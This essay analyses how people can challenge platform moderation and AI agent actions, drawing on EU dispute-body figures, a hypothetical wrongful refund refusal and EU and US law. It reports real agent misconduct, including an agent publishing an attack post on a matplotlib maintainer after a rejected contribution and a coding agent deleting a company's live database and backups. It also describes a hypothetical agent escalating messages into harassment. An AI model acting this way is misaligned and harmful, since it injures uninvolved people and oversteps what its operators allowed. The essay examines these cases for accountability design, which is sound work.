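Several headline rates from the two bodies describe different sets of disputes:

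| Rate | Body | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | Appeals Centre Europe | Rulings against the platform | Removals reviewed with the content |
| 59% | Appeals Centre Europe | Rulings against the platform | All 2,907 disputes reviewed with the content |
| 72% | Appeals Centre Europe | Default decisions | All 10,285 decisions |
| 88% | Appeals Centre Europe | Rulings for the user, including defaults | All 10,285 decisions |
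| 72.1% | User Rights | Platform's assessment failed | Cases with a substantive legal review |
| 84.4% | User Rights | Platform's decision unjustified | All concluded cases |

The 72% and 72.1% figures measure very different things. Appeals Centre Europe's figure counts cases in which nobody reviewed the content, while User Rights' figure comes from the cases that reviewers examined most fully.

The 88% is the sum of 1,714 reviewed rulings and 7,378 defaults, divided by all decisions. If Meta stopped supplying content, this rate would rise even though Meta's moderation would be no worse. The 84.4% at User Rights probably includes defaults too. Where User Rights expected a platform to send content it had restricted, 66% of decisions were based on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user.

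The 59% is more informative because reviewers had seen the content, but it depends on the mix of cases. Suspensions made up 44% of eligible disputes and only about 5% of reviewed ones. If every type of dispute had the same share of the reviewed cases as of the eligible ones, and the rate for each type stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 49%. (The suspensions that platforms did document may be unusual, so this isn't a better estimate of what a full review would find.)

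A few complainants also have a large effect on the overall success rate. Three organisations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, over a third of the total, and won 68% of them. Without their cases, the success rate would be about 54%.

None of these figures is an error rate, because users choose what to challenge and most never go to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe received about 1,700 eligible disputes about TikTok in a year, while TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in six months. A default decision also contains no finding that the platform made a mistake.

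The rates for particular rules are more useful to someone like Ana. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65 of the 100 removals it reviewed under rules on restricted goods and services, which would probably cover her knife. It overturned 48% of removals for nudity. For content that platforms left up, it ruled against them in 70% of hate speech cases but only 31% of misinformation cases. These differences could reflect which cases people bring, but a platform can still use them to decide where to start a random re-review.

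### Fees and the quality of review

Platforms also have complaints about the system. MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025) summarises a paper from the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, whose concerns include uneven expertise, opaque fees and rising costs. Sullivan and colleagues, from the same association, focus on fees. All eleven bodies are free to users, and the platform pays even when it wins. They argue that this rewards the number of disputes over their quality.

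The argument that outside dispute bodies improve content moderation rests partly on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, which helped inspire Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Participants played a game that imitated content moderation, and platforms made more accurate decisions when users could appeal to an outside body. In the game, the rulings were binding, and the user paid a significant fee that the platform refunded only if the user won. The EU adopted neither condition, so the experiment can't show that the present system improves moderation.

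Users choose which dispute body hears their case, so a body that charges even a nominal fee will lose cases to one that doesn't. Hungary's regulator set a fee of about €10 for its national body, then dropped the fee in March 2026. Competition for cases could also favour bodies that rule for users more often, which gives platforms some reason to distrust high reversal rates.

There is less evidence that free filing has filled the system with bad cases. The ODS Network says its members' data shows no worrying pattern of abuse. The three organisations with over 1,000 reviewed disputes won more often than other complainants, so their heavy use of the system didn't mean their cases were poor. But the dispute bodies earn fees from the cases they decide, so an outside review of their rulings would be better evidence than complainants' success rates.

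Early correction could reduce the cost for everyone. At User Rights, 35.8% of completed cases ended because the platform changed its decision at the start, though the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. Some platforms then argue that no dispute exists and refuse to pay. The ODS Network insists that they still owe a fee for the work already done, but accepts that the dispute body may adjust it. A clearly lower fee for early correction would give platforms a reason to examine a case properly before sending it to an outside reviewer.

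The quality of the written rulings also matters, because a platform has more reason to reconsider when a ruling identifies the rule the platform misread. A default decision can't identify that rule because the reviewer never saw the post. Appeals Centre Europe plans to explain its decisions in more detail, which is partly an admission that it has explained too little.

### After a ruling for the user

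User Rights measures how often its rulings take effect with an "effectiveness" rate, the share of disputes in which the platform gives in early, follows a ruling for the user, or was right from the start. In 2025, the rate was 64.9% overall, nearly 90% at TikTok, and about 13% for Meta's platforms.

The effectiveness rate counts disputes that the platform wins, which makes it look better to a regulator than to a user. Suppose that, out of 100 disputes, the platform gives in before a ruling in 20, wins 30 and loses 50, but follows only 10 of the rulings against it. The effectiveness rate is 60%, although users get what they asked for in only 30% of disputes. User Rights also reports this lower share, which was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% for Meta's platforms.

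Appeals Centre Europe has no comparable figures because platforms don't consistently tell it how they acted on its decisions. It can point to successes, such as the case of a Czech photographer who filed a dispute in December 2025 over an artistic nude that Facebook had removed. Meta restored the picture in March 2026 after losing the dispute. But after sending more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' cases, the Appeals Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had implemented. In March 2026 it also reviewed 20 racist posts about a Champions League match and ruled against Instagram every time, but several of the posts stayed up.

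Hughes (2026) argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that such rulings still matter because together they reveal recurring failures. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, which has shared its findings with the EU's board of national regulators. Sharing them may well help future users, although the person who filed the dispute receives only a letter.

Lawmakers made the rulings non-binding because, according to Sullivan and colleagues, experts and policymakers feared that binding ones would hand the work of courts to private organisations. The ODS Network wants platforms to say whether they will comply with a ruling, to give specific reasons if they won't, and to refuse only for a compelling reason, such as a clear error in the ruling. It doesn't ask for binding rulings, so the final decision would stay with the platform, but requiring an answer would show whether Meta disagrees with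 the rulings or ignores them.

Under the present rules, a platform that withholds the evidence loses by default and owes the dispute body a fee, but it can keep the account suspended. The woman removed from consideration for the flat could likewise win her dispute and still lose the chance to rent it. If the landlord no longer has the message that his agent read as a withdrawal, a reviewer might rule for her by default after someone else has moved in.

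## Deciding which agent actions should be open to challenge

In platform moderation, one company chooses from a short list of outcomes, and it can usually contact the affected user and reverse the decision. An AI agent's action may have none of these features, so each lesson from the platforms needs checking before anyone applies it to agents.

### A refused refund

Tom returns a €180 coffee machine to an online retailer. A warehouse worker scans the wrong box, and the retailer's system records a parcel weighing 300 grams. The retailer's AI customer-service agent, instructed to reduce refund fraud, treats this as an empty-box return. It refuses the refund, closes Tom's account and sends a fraud flag to a payment company.

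The retailer is the principal. Tom and his wife, Julia, are both affected people. Julia uses the same card and finds a month later that another shop won't accept it. Tom learns of the refusal by email and will discover the closed account when he next tries to log in, but neither of them can see the flag.

The agent took three separate actions, and the retailer could be right about one and wrong about another. If Tom had really sent back an empty box, refusing the refund would be correct, but closing his account over a single parcel might still be excessive.

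The actions also differ in how far the retailer can undo them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agent actions into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). An action is fully restorable (R1) only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the principal can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. By their criteria, Tom's case would probably look like this:

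| Action | What it takes to undo | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Refund refused | Pay the €180, perhaps with interest | R2, compensable |
| Account closed | Staff reopen it, if the retailer kept the data | R3, hard to recover |
| Fraud flag sent | Nothing can recall it, though a correction may limit further harm | R4, irreversible |

People will disagree about some of these classes. Sufi reviewed 150 tools that agents use, mostly by approving ratings an AI had suggested. He rated 148 of them and matched the original class for only 75. The three conditions for full restoration are still useful, because someone can check each against the facts.

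### Which platform lessons survive

Platforms choose from a fixed list of restrictions, while a general-purpose agent can cancel a booking, edit a colleague's file or write to a stranger. Any fixed list of agent actions would soon need an "other" category, which would probably fill up as it did in the Transparency Database. A list of effects would work better: the person lost money, lost access to something, had a record changed, or had something said about them to others. People would still need a specific reason for the action in order to challenge it. Tom can dispute "the parcel weighed 300 grams" with a postal receipt showing four kilos, but "suspicious activity" gives him no specific claim to disprove.

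The second difference is that the retailer may not know whom its agent has affected. It has Tom's email address but has never heard of Julia. Extending the DSA's exemption for users without contact details to agents would leave out the people who most need to be told. The lesson about silent decisions therefore applies even more strongly to agents, and the retailer would need to recheck a random sample of its fraud flags.

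Responsibility for an agent's action is also divided among more companies. Facebook writes the rule, runs the software, removes the photograph and keeps the evidence. In Tom's case, the retailer wrote the instructions, but another company may have built the agent, a third may have trained the model, and the payment company decides what to do with the flag. Outside dispute bodies often failed to get evidence from a single platform, and they would find it harder to get it from four companies. One company therefore has to answer the complaint and gather the evidence from the others. The principal is the natural choice because it chose the agent and benefits from its work.

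Platforms usually act first and hear complaints afterwards. This is tolerable for Ana's photograph, which Facebook can put back, but it doesn't suit a fraud flag that other companies may act on within minutes. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. The retailer could ask Tom for proof of postage before sending the flag, which would take very little effort.

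### Four questions for choosing what needs notice and review

A designer can't offer notice and review for everything an agent does, and most people wouldn't want it. Four questions narrow the field:

1. **What does the action change for a person?** Refusing or ignoring a request counts, just as the DSA lets people challenge a platform's decision to leave a reported post up. If nothing changes for anyone, the action needs no notice.
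2. **How far can the principal undo it, and for how long?** If it can fully undo the action, review can come afterwards. If it can't, a person should check any serious action first.
3. **Did the person appoint the agent?** Someone who did can set limits and ask for a report. Anyone else needs a route that doesn't depend on having an account with the principal or access to the agent.
4. **Could the person discover the action unaided, and find out whom to contact, while an objection would still help?** If not, the principal has to tell them.

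The answers lead to different treatment for actions that the same agent may take within a minute:

| Action | Can the principal undo it? | Did the person appoint the agent? | Would they find out? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent compares Tom's parcel with earlier returns | Nothing to undo | No | No | Record only |
| Refund refused | Yes, by paying | No | Yes | Reasons and a complaint route in the refusal |
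| Account closed | Mostly | No | At the next login | Notice the same day, then review on request |
| Fraud flag sent | No | No | Probably not | A person checks first, then notice |
| Flat enquiry marked "withdrawn" | Until someone rents the flat | No | No | Immediate notice |
| Agent buys its own user a non-refundable ticket | No | Yes | Yes | Agent asks the user before paying |

Irreversibility alone would be a poor test. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate disclosure to an outsider in R4, and they suggest barring agents from R4 actions without authorisation. Taken literally, this would stop the retailer's agent from telling a customer the opening hours unless it had authorisation. They also warn against substituting reversibility for severity, so the effect on a person comes first in the list.

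Appointing an agent doesn't guarantee protection either. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal position as murky even for people whose own agent makes a bad purchase. But those people at least know they have an agent and can look at what it bought.

The retailer can tell Tom the recorded weight without revealing how it scores returns, which addresses the objection that specific reasons help people who act in bad faith. If the retailer is gathering evidence for the police, it could reasonably delay telling him for a short time, but not withhold the information permanently.

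Notifying Julia is harder. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes finding and notifying everyone an agent affects as a difficult engineering and governance problem. The retailer can't notify Julia because it doesn't know she exists, but the payment company knows when it blocks her purchase. It could tell her that a merchant's fraud report caused the block and explain where to dispute it. When the principal can't identify an affected person, the company that directly affects them has to send the notice.

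Some errors harm many people so slightly that nobody will bother to complain. If a retailer's agent gives 10,000 customers the wrong return deadline, a right to challenge each answer would achieve little. Random checks would find the error, and the retailer could then extend the deadline for everyone.

### Turning thousands of steps into one action

The agent handling Tom's case might take several hundred steps, most of them only to read a file or search the returns policy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows why a single step is the wrong thing to challenge. Anthropic had its Claude model classify 998,481 tool calls, which are an agent's individual requests to use a tool. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

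Those figures count individual calls. A person's case can involve many calls, so it may be much more likely to include an irreversible one. If a case takes 250 calls and the 0.8% that are irreversible are spread evenly, every case includes two. The real distribution is probably uneven, since nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. Anthropic couldn't measure it because it had no reliable way to link separate calls from its business customers into sequences.

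It is better to define the unit open to challenge by its effect. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, separates internal reasoning from actions with side effects, such as a payment, an email or a change to a database. It counts an action if the outside world would have been different had the agent done nothing and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change.

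That definition works for pricing insurance but is a little too narrow for complaints. It doesn't cover a request that the agent ignores, because the result is the same as doing nothing. It could also exclude an account lock that the agent can lift at will, even if the customer lost a booking in the meantime. Platforms already use a similar gap when they argue that an expired restriction leaves nothing to dispute.

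With those two additions, a designer can group the steps as follows:

1. Mark each step that changed something outside the agent, including a refusal or a failure to respond.
2. Combine the steps that had the same effect on the same person.
3. Attach the steps that led to that effect, such as reading the parcel's weight, as evidence.
4. Give each group its own reference number, and link the groups that depend on the same fact.

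The several hundred steps in Tom's case become three actions that share one fact. If he treated them as a single action, the retailer could pay the refund and close his complaint while the flag stayed in place. If he had to challenge individual steps, he would need to know that the agent had read a weight from the wrong box in one of them. Because the three actions are linked, when Tom proves the weight was wrong, the retailer has to reconsider all of them, including the flag he may not have mentioned.

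Sometimes an agent's actions are harmful only when taken together. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that a company has told to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-inducing messages work and escalates them until they amount to harassment. No single message may be worth challenging, so the customer has to be able to challenge the whole series.

### What published descriptions of agents leave out

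Someone designing a complaint route for an agent will find few examples to copy. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about systems that act through tools: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. For each function, they recorded whether a document described it clearly, partly, unclearly or not at all.

| Function | Clearly described | Partly described |
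|---|---|---|
| The tools an agent acts through | 40 | 15 |
| Traces of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 |
| A pause before a consequential step | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 |

Recovery meant a way to undo, pause, compensate for or otherwise repair an effect on the outside world, so an agent retrying its task didn't count. Contestability meant that a person could challenge an action and get a review or a remedy, so a feedback form wasn't enough. No document about a working agent clearly met the contestability test. The only document that did was a general framework for designing contestable AI.

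Most importantly, 30 of the documents, nearly half, made clear that agents affect people other than their users, but only one explained what those people could do about it.

The review doesn't show that agents in use lack complaint procedures. A paper about how well an agent books flights is unlikely to describe an airline's complaints office, and none of the 46 research papers clearly described contestability. A company may also keep its complaints procedure in its terms of service. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, which favours papers of this kind, and one person coded them with no second coder to check the work. The large "partly" column depends especially on that person's judgement, but moving a few documents between columns wouldn't close a gap of 40 to 1.

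Their review of retail and airline agents discusses a situation similar to Tom's. They point out that such an agent can follow company policy and leave a complete log while the person it affected still has no reference number, named reviewer or remedy.

### Two documented cases

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change because the project requires human involvement in new contributions. The agent then published a long blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

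He easily found the post, but he had nobody to complain to. The operator eventually came forward, still anonymously, and admitted not reading the post before it went up. The operator had kept the agent running for six days afterwards and switched between several companies' models, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

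How far the agent acted on its own remains uncertain. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. These are the estimates of the person harmed, though he gives evidence for each. The uncertainty did not affect his ability to object, because he could not reach the operator in any of these cases.

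The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never said. It took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated them. This was the second false publication about Shambaugh within days, and only the one with an identifiable publisher came down.

The other case involved PocketOS, whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same command wiped the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent worked for PocketOS, but the rental firms also lost service, which presumably affected drivers with bookings who had never heard of PocketOS.

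Nobody defended the deletion, so this harm needed no formal challenge. The rental firms needed their data back, and PC Gamer's *Here we go again* credits the cloud provider, Railway, with eventually restoring it. When everyone agrees that an agent was wrong, a complaint form that asks victims to prove the error only delays the repair. Contestability matters most when the principal believes that the agent was right, as Tom's retailer does.

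### Whether ordinary remedies are enough

Many lawyers and regulators would say that Tom needs no new rights. The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) includes a refund agent as an example and warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts are also holding businesses to what their chatbots tell customers.

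Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that the law has long protected people who deal with someone else's human agent because nobody would want to deal with agents if principals could keep the profits and disown the harm. Supporters of ordinary remedies can also argue that sending a notice for every small action would make the few important ones easy to miss, and that customers mostly want to reach someone who can fix the problem. From January 2027, California businesses must try to connect customers using a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

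This argument works well for the refused refund. Tom knows what happened and which company did it, and he has a contract with that company. Even so, he could reach a person and still not get his money. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary on similar rules proposed in New York City, notes that the required logs would show whether a customer reached a person, but not whether that person corrected the charge.

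The case for new rights rests on people who can't tell that they are dealing with an agent, or whose agent it is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 21 of 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and only seven published stable technical details that a website could use to recognise them. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a misconfigured agent that floods a service with millions of queries an hour. The service can see the traffic but can't tell whose account it comes from.

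Liability doesn't solve this by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a liability rule can work only if someone can trace the harm to whoever caused it. Outsiders are also in a less certain legal position than Tom. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a contract between companies usually gives an outsider no remedy, so that person must rely on the general law of negligence and agency. It is still unsettled how those rules would apply when several agents cause the harm together.

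The two sides are mostly talking about different actions, and the fourth question separates them. If people can discover the action and the company behind it, better customer service may be enough, and those who want new rights should have to show that it isn't. Better service won't help people who can't discover these things, because they won't contact the company.

The smallest new right would let people find out who is responsible for an agent that has affected them. It would have given Shambaugh someone to write to, and it would be far less burdensome than requiring a notice for every action. It wouldn't help Julia, because she has no reason to suspect that an agent was involved in her card being declined.

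## Finding the legal rights that already apply

Tom has some rights against the retailer, but no single EU law gives him notice, reasons, human review and correction for everything its agent did. He would have to rely on several laws, most of which were written with other problems in mind. The table applies each law to the refused refund, the closed account and the fraud flag.

| Law | Trigger | What it gives | Gap for Tom |
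|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Reasons on request, human review, a chance to contest | May not apply if a person took part; no notice when the decision is made |
| GDPR, Articles 16 and 19 | Inaccurate personal data | Correction, which the company must pass on to recipients | Corrects the recorded weight, not the decision |
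| AI Act, Article 50 | Direct contact with an AI system | Notice that it is AI | No reasons, review or correction |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | Reasons on request | Retail refunds aren't on the list |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Use of a high-risk system | Logs; for listed uses, notice too | Same list, and starts in December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | An automated system takes or supports a decision about a platform worker | Notice, reasons, human review, correction | Tom is a customer |
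| DSA | A host restricts content or an account over what the user posted | Notice, reasons, complaint, outside review | A returned parcel isn't a post |

Ordinary consumer law is Tom's best way to get his money back. If he withdrew from the purchase within the 14 days that EU law allows for online orders, the retailer owes him the refund once it has the machine or he proves that he sent it. This applies whether a person or an AI agent refused the refund. But the right to a refund doesn't extend to reopening his account or withdrawing the flag.

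### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, prohibits fully automated decisions about people that have legal or "similarly significant" effects. The National Law Review lists consent and necessity for a contract among the exceptions. The agent closed Tom's account without human involvement, and ending a customer's contract has a legal effect. He could argue that refusing the refund also has a legal effect, since it denies him money he is owed.

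If the retailer relies on consent or contract necessity, it must let Tom give his side, contest the result and have a person look at the case. A national law can also authorise such decisions, for instance to monitor fraud, but that law must set the safeguards. If none of these exceptions applies, the decision was unlawful from the start.

The retailer's easiest way to avoid Article 22 is to say that a person took part in the decision. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, calls the word "solely" in that article a long-standing concern. European data protection regulators don't accept token involvement, but Tom can't see whether an employee studied his case or just clicked "approve". A retailer that labelled its decisions "partially automated", as Facebook did, could tell him that Article 22 doesn't cover his case.

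The fraud flag raises a different problem, because the retailer sent it and another company acted on it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that the agency only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. Otherwise the person could be unable to hold either company to account, since the lender usually can't explain the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it.

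Tom could argue that the retailer's flag works like SCHUFA's score. If the payment company blocks cards largely because of such flags, sending one would be an automated decision for which the retailer is responsible. The argument might fail because the ruling concerned a probability value about someone's ability to pay, and a flag may be only one of many signals that the payment company weighs. Tom would need evidence of how the payment company makes its decisions to show that it "draws strongly" on flags.

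### What the company has to explain

A second case shows what Tom could ask for. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes how a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the agency hadn't given her meaningful information about the logic involved, and another court then asked the CJEU what the agency had to do in practice. The small sum is encouraging for Tom, although the CJEU wasn't asked whether losing such a contract is a significant effect.

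In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that the customer could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or algorithm isn't enough. It may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

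A sufficient answer for Tom could be two sentences long: "We recorded your parcel at 300 grams, and the machine weighs about four kilos. Had we recorded the right weight, we would have paid the refund." He could then send his postal receipt. Facebook's stock sentences would be far from sufficient.

The words "actually applied" matter because an AI agent can later give a fluent explanation that has little to do with why it acted. The retailer would need to know what the agent did at the time.

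A company can't refuse access just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake.

Tom would have more legal protection against a public authority. Brandes explains that EU law imposes a general duty to state reasons, and that US courts judge a federal agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones. A retailer has no such general duty. It could refuse a refund because of the parcel's weight and, if that reason turns out to be wrong, defend the refusal by saying the parcel came back late.

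The GDPR's right to correction may help Tom more than its rules on automated decisions, because it applies whether or not a person took part in the decision. The recorded weight is wrong and linked to his name. If the retailer corrects it, Article 19 requires the retailer to tell everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This duty clearly covers the payment company if the retailer sent the weight along with the flag. If it sent only the flag, Tom would have to show that the flag itself is inaccurate data. Even if the payment company accepts the correction, it could keep the block for another reason.

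### The AI Act's explanation comes before its records

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, gives people a separate right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that a deployer (the organisation using the system) takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. A decision can qualify even if a person made it with the system's help, so Article 86 covers cases that the word "solely" excludes from the GDPR. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to review or change the decision.

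The high-risk systems are those in Annex III, which lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Deciding Tom's refund is not one of these uses. The public benefits in the European Commission's *Essential Services* are ones that authorities grant or withdraw. The entry on creditworthiness is closer to Tom's case, but it excludes systems that detect financial fraud. If the agent had refused to let Tom pay for the machine in instalments because it judged him a poor credit risk, he could have asked for an explanation.

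Even a listed use can escape. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* describes a filter for systems that perform a narrow procedural task or improve the result of a finished human activity. (A system that profiles people can't use the filter.)

In July 2026, the EU postponed much of the Act through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. These dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026):

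| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Explain a decision on request (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Keep logs and inform people, for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep logs, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Comply, for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the first duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk. DAC Beachcroft explains that providers must design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless that is reasonably obvious. This would help Tom if he chatted with the agent, but not Julia, whose card stopped working without any conversation.

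The European Commission's *Article 26* will later require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months and to tell people about AI-assisted decisions. Because of the Omnibus, for sixteen months people can ask for an explanation while the company has no duty under the Act to keep the logs that would support one, or to tell them that AI was involved. The six-month minimum is also short for harms that surface late. If Julia's card had failed seven months after the flag, the log might already have been deleted.

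A company could even argue that Article 86 can't be used yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists August 2026 as its start date. The Omnibus kept that date but postponed the section that defines which systems are high-risk. It also provides that the Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from that date. Read literally, this could exempt an unchanged credit-scoring system from Article 86 indefinitely.

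The opposing argument is that a right that starts in 2026 would be pointless if nobody could use it until the end of 2027, and that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Until a court decides, a deployer would be unwise to base its complaints process on the narrower reading. An agent's developer may also replace the underlying model often, and each replacement could count as a significant change.

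### The rights of platform workers

Suppose the courier who collected Tom's parcel works through a delivery app, and the app's own agent blames her for the missing machine and suspends her account. The Platform Work Directive, a 2024 EU law on people who find work through digital platforms, would give her much stronger rights than Tom has.

The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, so the agent shouldn't have suspended her. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate her if it can't, and take steps to avoid such decisions in future.

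The duty to give reasons covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports, so the platform can't avoid it by having an employee approve the agent's recommendation. The retailer might try to avoid Article 22 that way.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. A directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company, so in a country that missed the deadline, the courier has to rely on the GDPR or existing national rules until the new law is in force. It is too early for evidence on whether the reviews work. The platforms will review their own decisions, and the DSA's record suggests that they may give workers boilerplate unless someone checks.

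### What the DSA reaches when an agent acts

Tom can't use the DSA's complaint procedure, which covers restrictions based on information that a user provides. The shop sells only its own goods, so it isn't hosting anything he posted. Even if it were a marketplace, the procedure wouldn't apply, because it closed his account over a parcel.

The DSA does cover what an agent publishes. If an agent posted an attack like the one on Shambaugh on a social network, a victim in the EU could report it as illegal content and complain if the platform left it up. If the platform removed it, the account's owner would receive the statement of reasons. Either way, the platform is accountable for its own decision about the post, but the DSA doesn't require the agent's operator to explain or correct anything.

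The Commission extended the law's reach on 31 August 2026 by designating ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that this was the first such designation of an AI chatbot. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the service's risks, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

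*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine call it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function. They argue that, in the meantime, OpenAI may have to include chat in its risk assessment as a "related system". The same argument might extend to ChatGPT's actions as an agent, at least where its failures are widespread enough to count as a systemic risk.

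That would help regulators and researchers more than users. If ChatGPT cancelled the wrong hotel booking, the designation wouldn't entitle the traveller to a statement of reasons, because a booking isn't a post. The Commission can fine a very large service up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA, as Peers notes, but the traveller would receive none of it.

### Rules outside the EU

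California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. A business must give notice before using the technology and explain its logic on request. It must also let people opt out, though in many cases it can instead offer an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision.

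California's list leaves out ordinary retail refunds but includes housing, so the woman removed from the landlord's list would do better there than under Annex III, which doesn't mention private rentals. But the rules bind only businesses above certain size thresholds, so they could cover a large letting company, though probably not a landlord with one flat.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, was broader. It covered decisions in which AI was a substantial factor, even if a person also took part. Someone who received an adverse decision would be told the principal reasons and could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. These are nearly all the rights Tom lacks, though they too apply only to listed subjects such as housing, lending and jobs. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 to leave time for changes, so the 2024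 text is useful as a model but may not reflect a company's current duties in Colorado.

Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can do, require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and make named people responsible. Following it would probably have stopped the fraud flag, because a person would have checked the evidence first. But the framework is voluntary, so Tom couldn't enforce it if the retailer ignored it.

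### Why the limits persist

Limiting the right to decisions made "solely" by software is reasonable, because software has some part in most business decisions and people could otherwise contest nearly every decision a bank sends them. Review by a person with the time and authority to disagree is also a safeguard. But a company can avoid the right by involving a person who has neither. The Platform Work Directive closes this gap by also covering decisions that software only supports, and it keeps the number of cases manageable by applying only to platform work.

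Lists of high-risk uses let companies know in advance whether they have duties, and spare them paperwork for trivial uses. They work well for a credit-scoring program, which does only one thing, but badly for a general-purpose agent. The retailer's agent might rely on the same mistaken record to refuse one customer an instalment plan and another a refund. Only the first customer would have a right to an explanation under Article 86.

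The usual argument for excluding fraud detection is that specific reasons help people who act in bad faith. But the exclusion depends on what the system is for, not on whether a suspicion is correct, so Tom loses the right even though the retailer is wrong to suspect him.

The European Parliament and Council blamed their postponement of the high-risk duties on delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. They wrote that complying had become more of a burden than expected, and that further measures should not reduce the level of protection. The concern about burden is fair, because companies might have spent heavily on records that didn't fit the eventual standards. The claim about protection is harder to accept, because someone turned down by a bank in early 2027 won't get a notice that the original timetable would have required.

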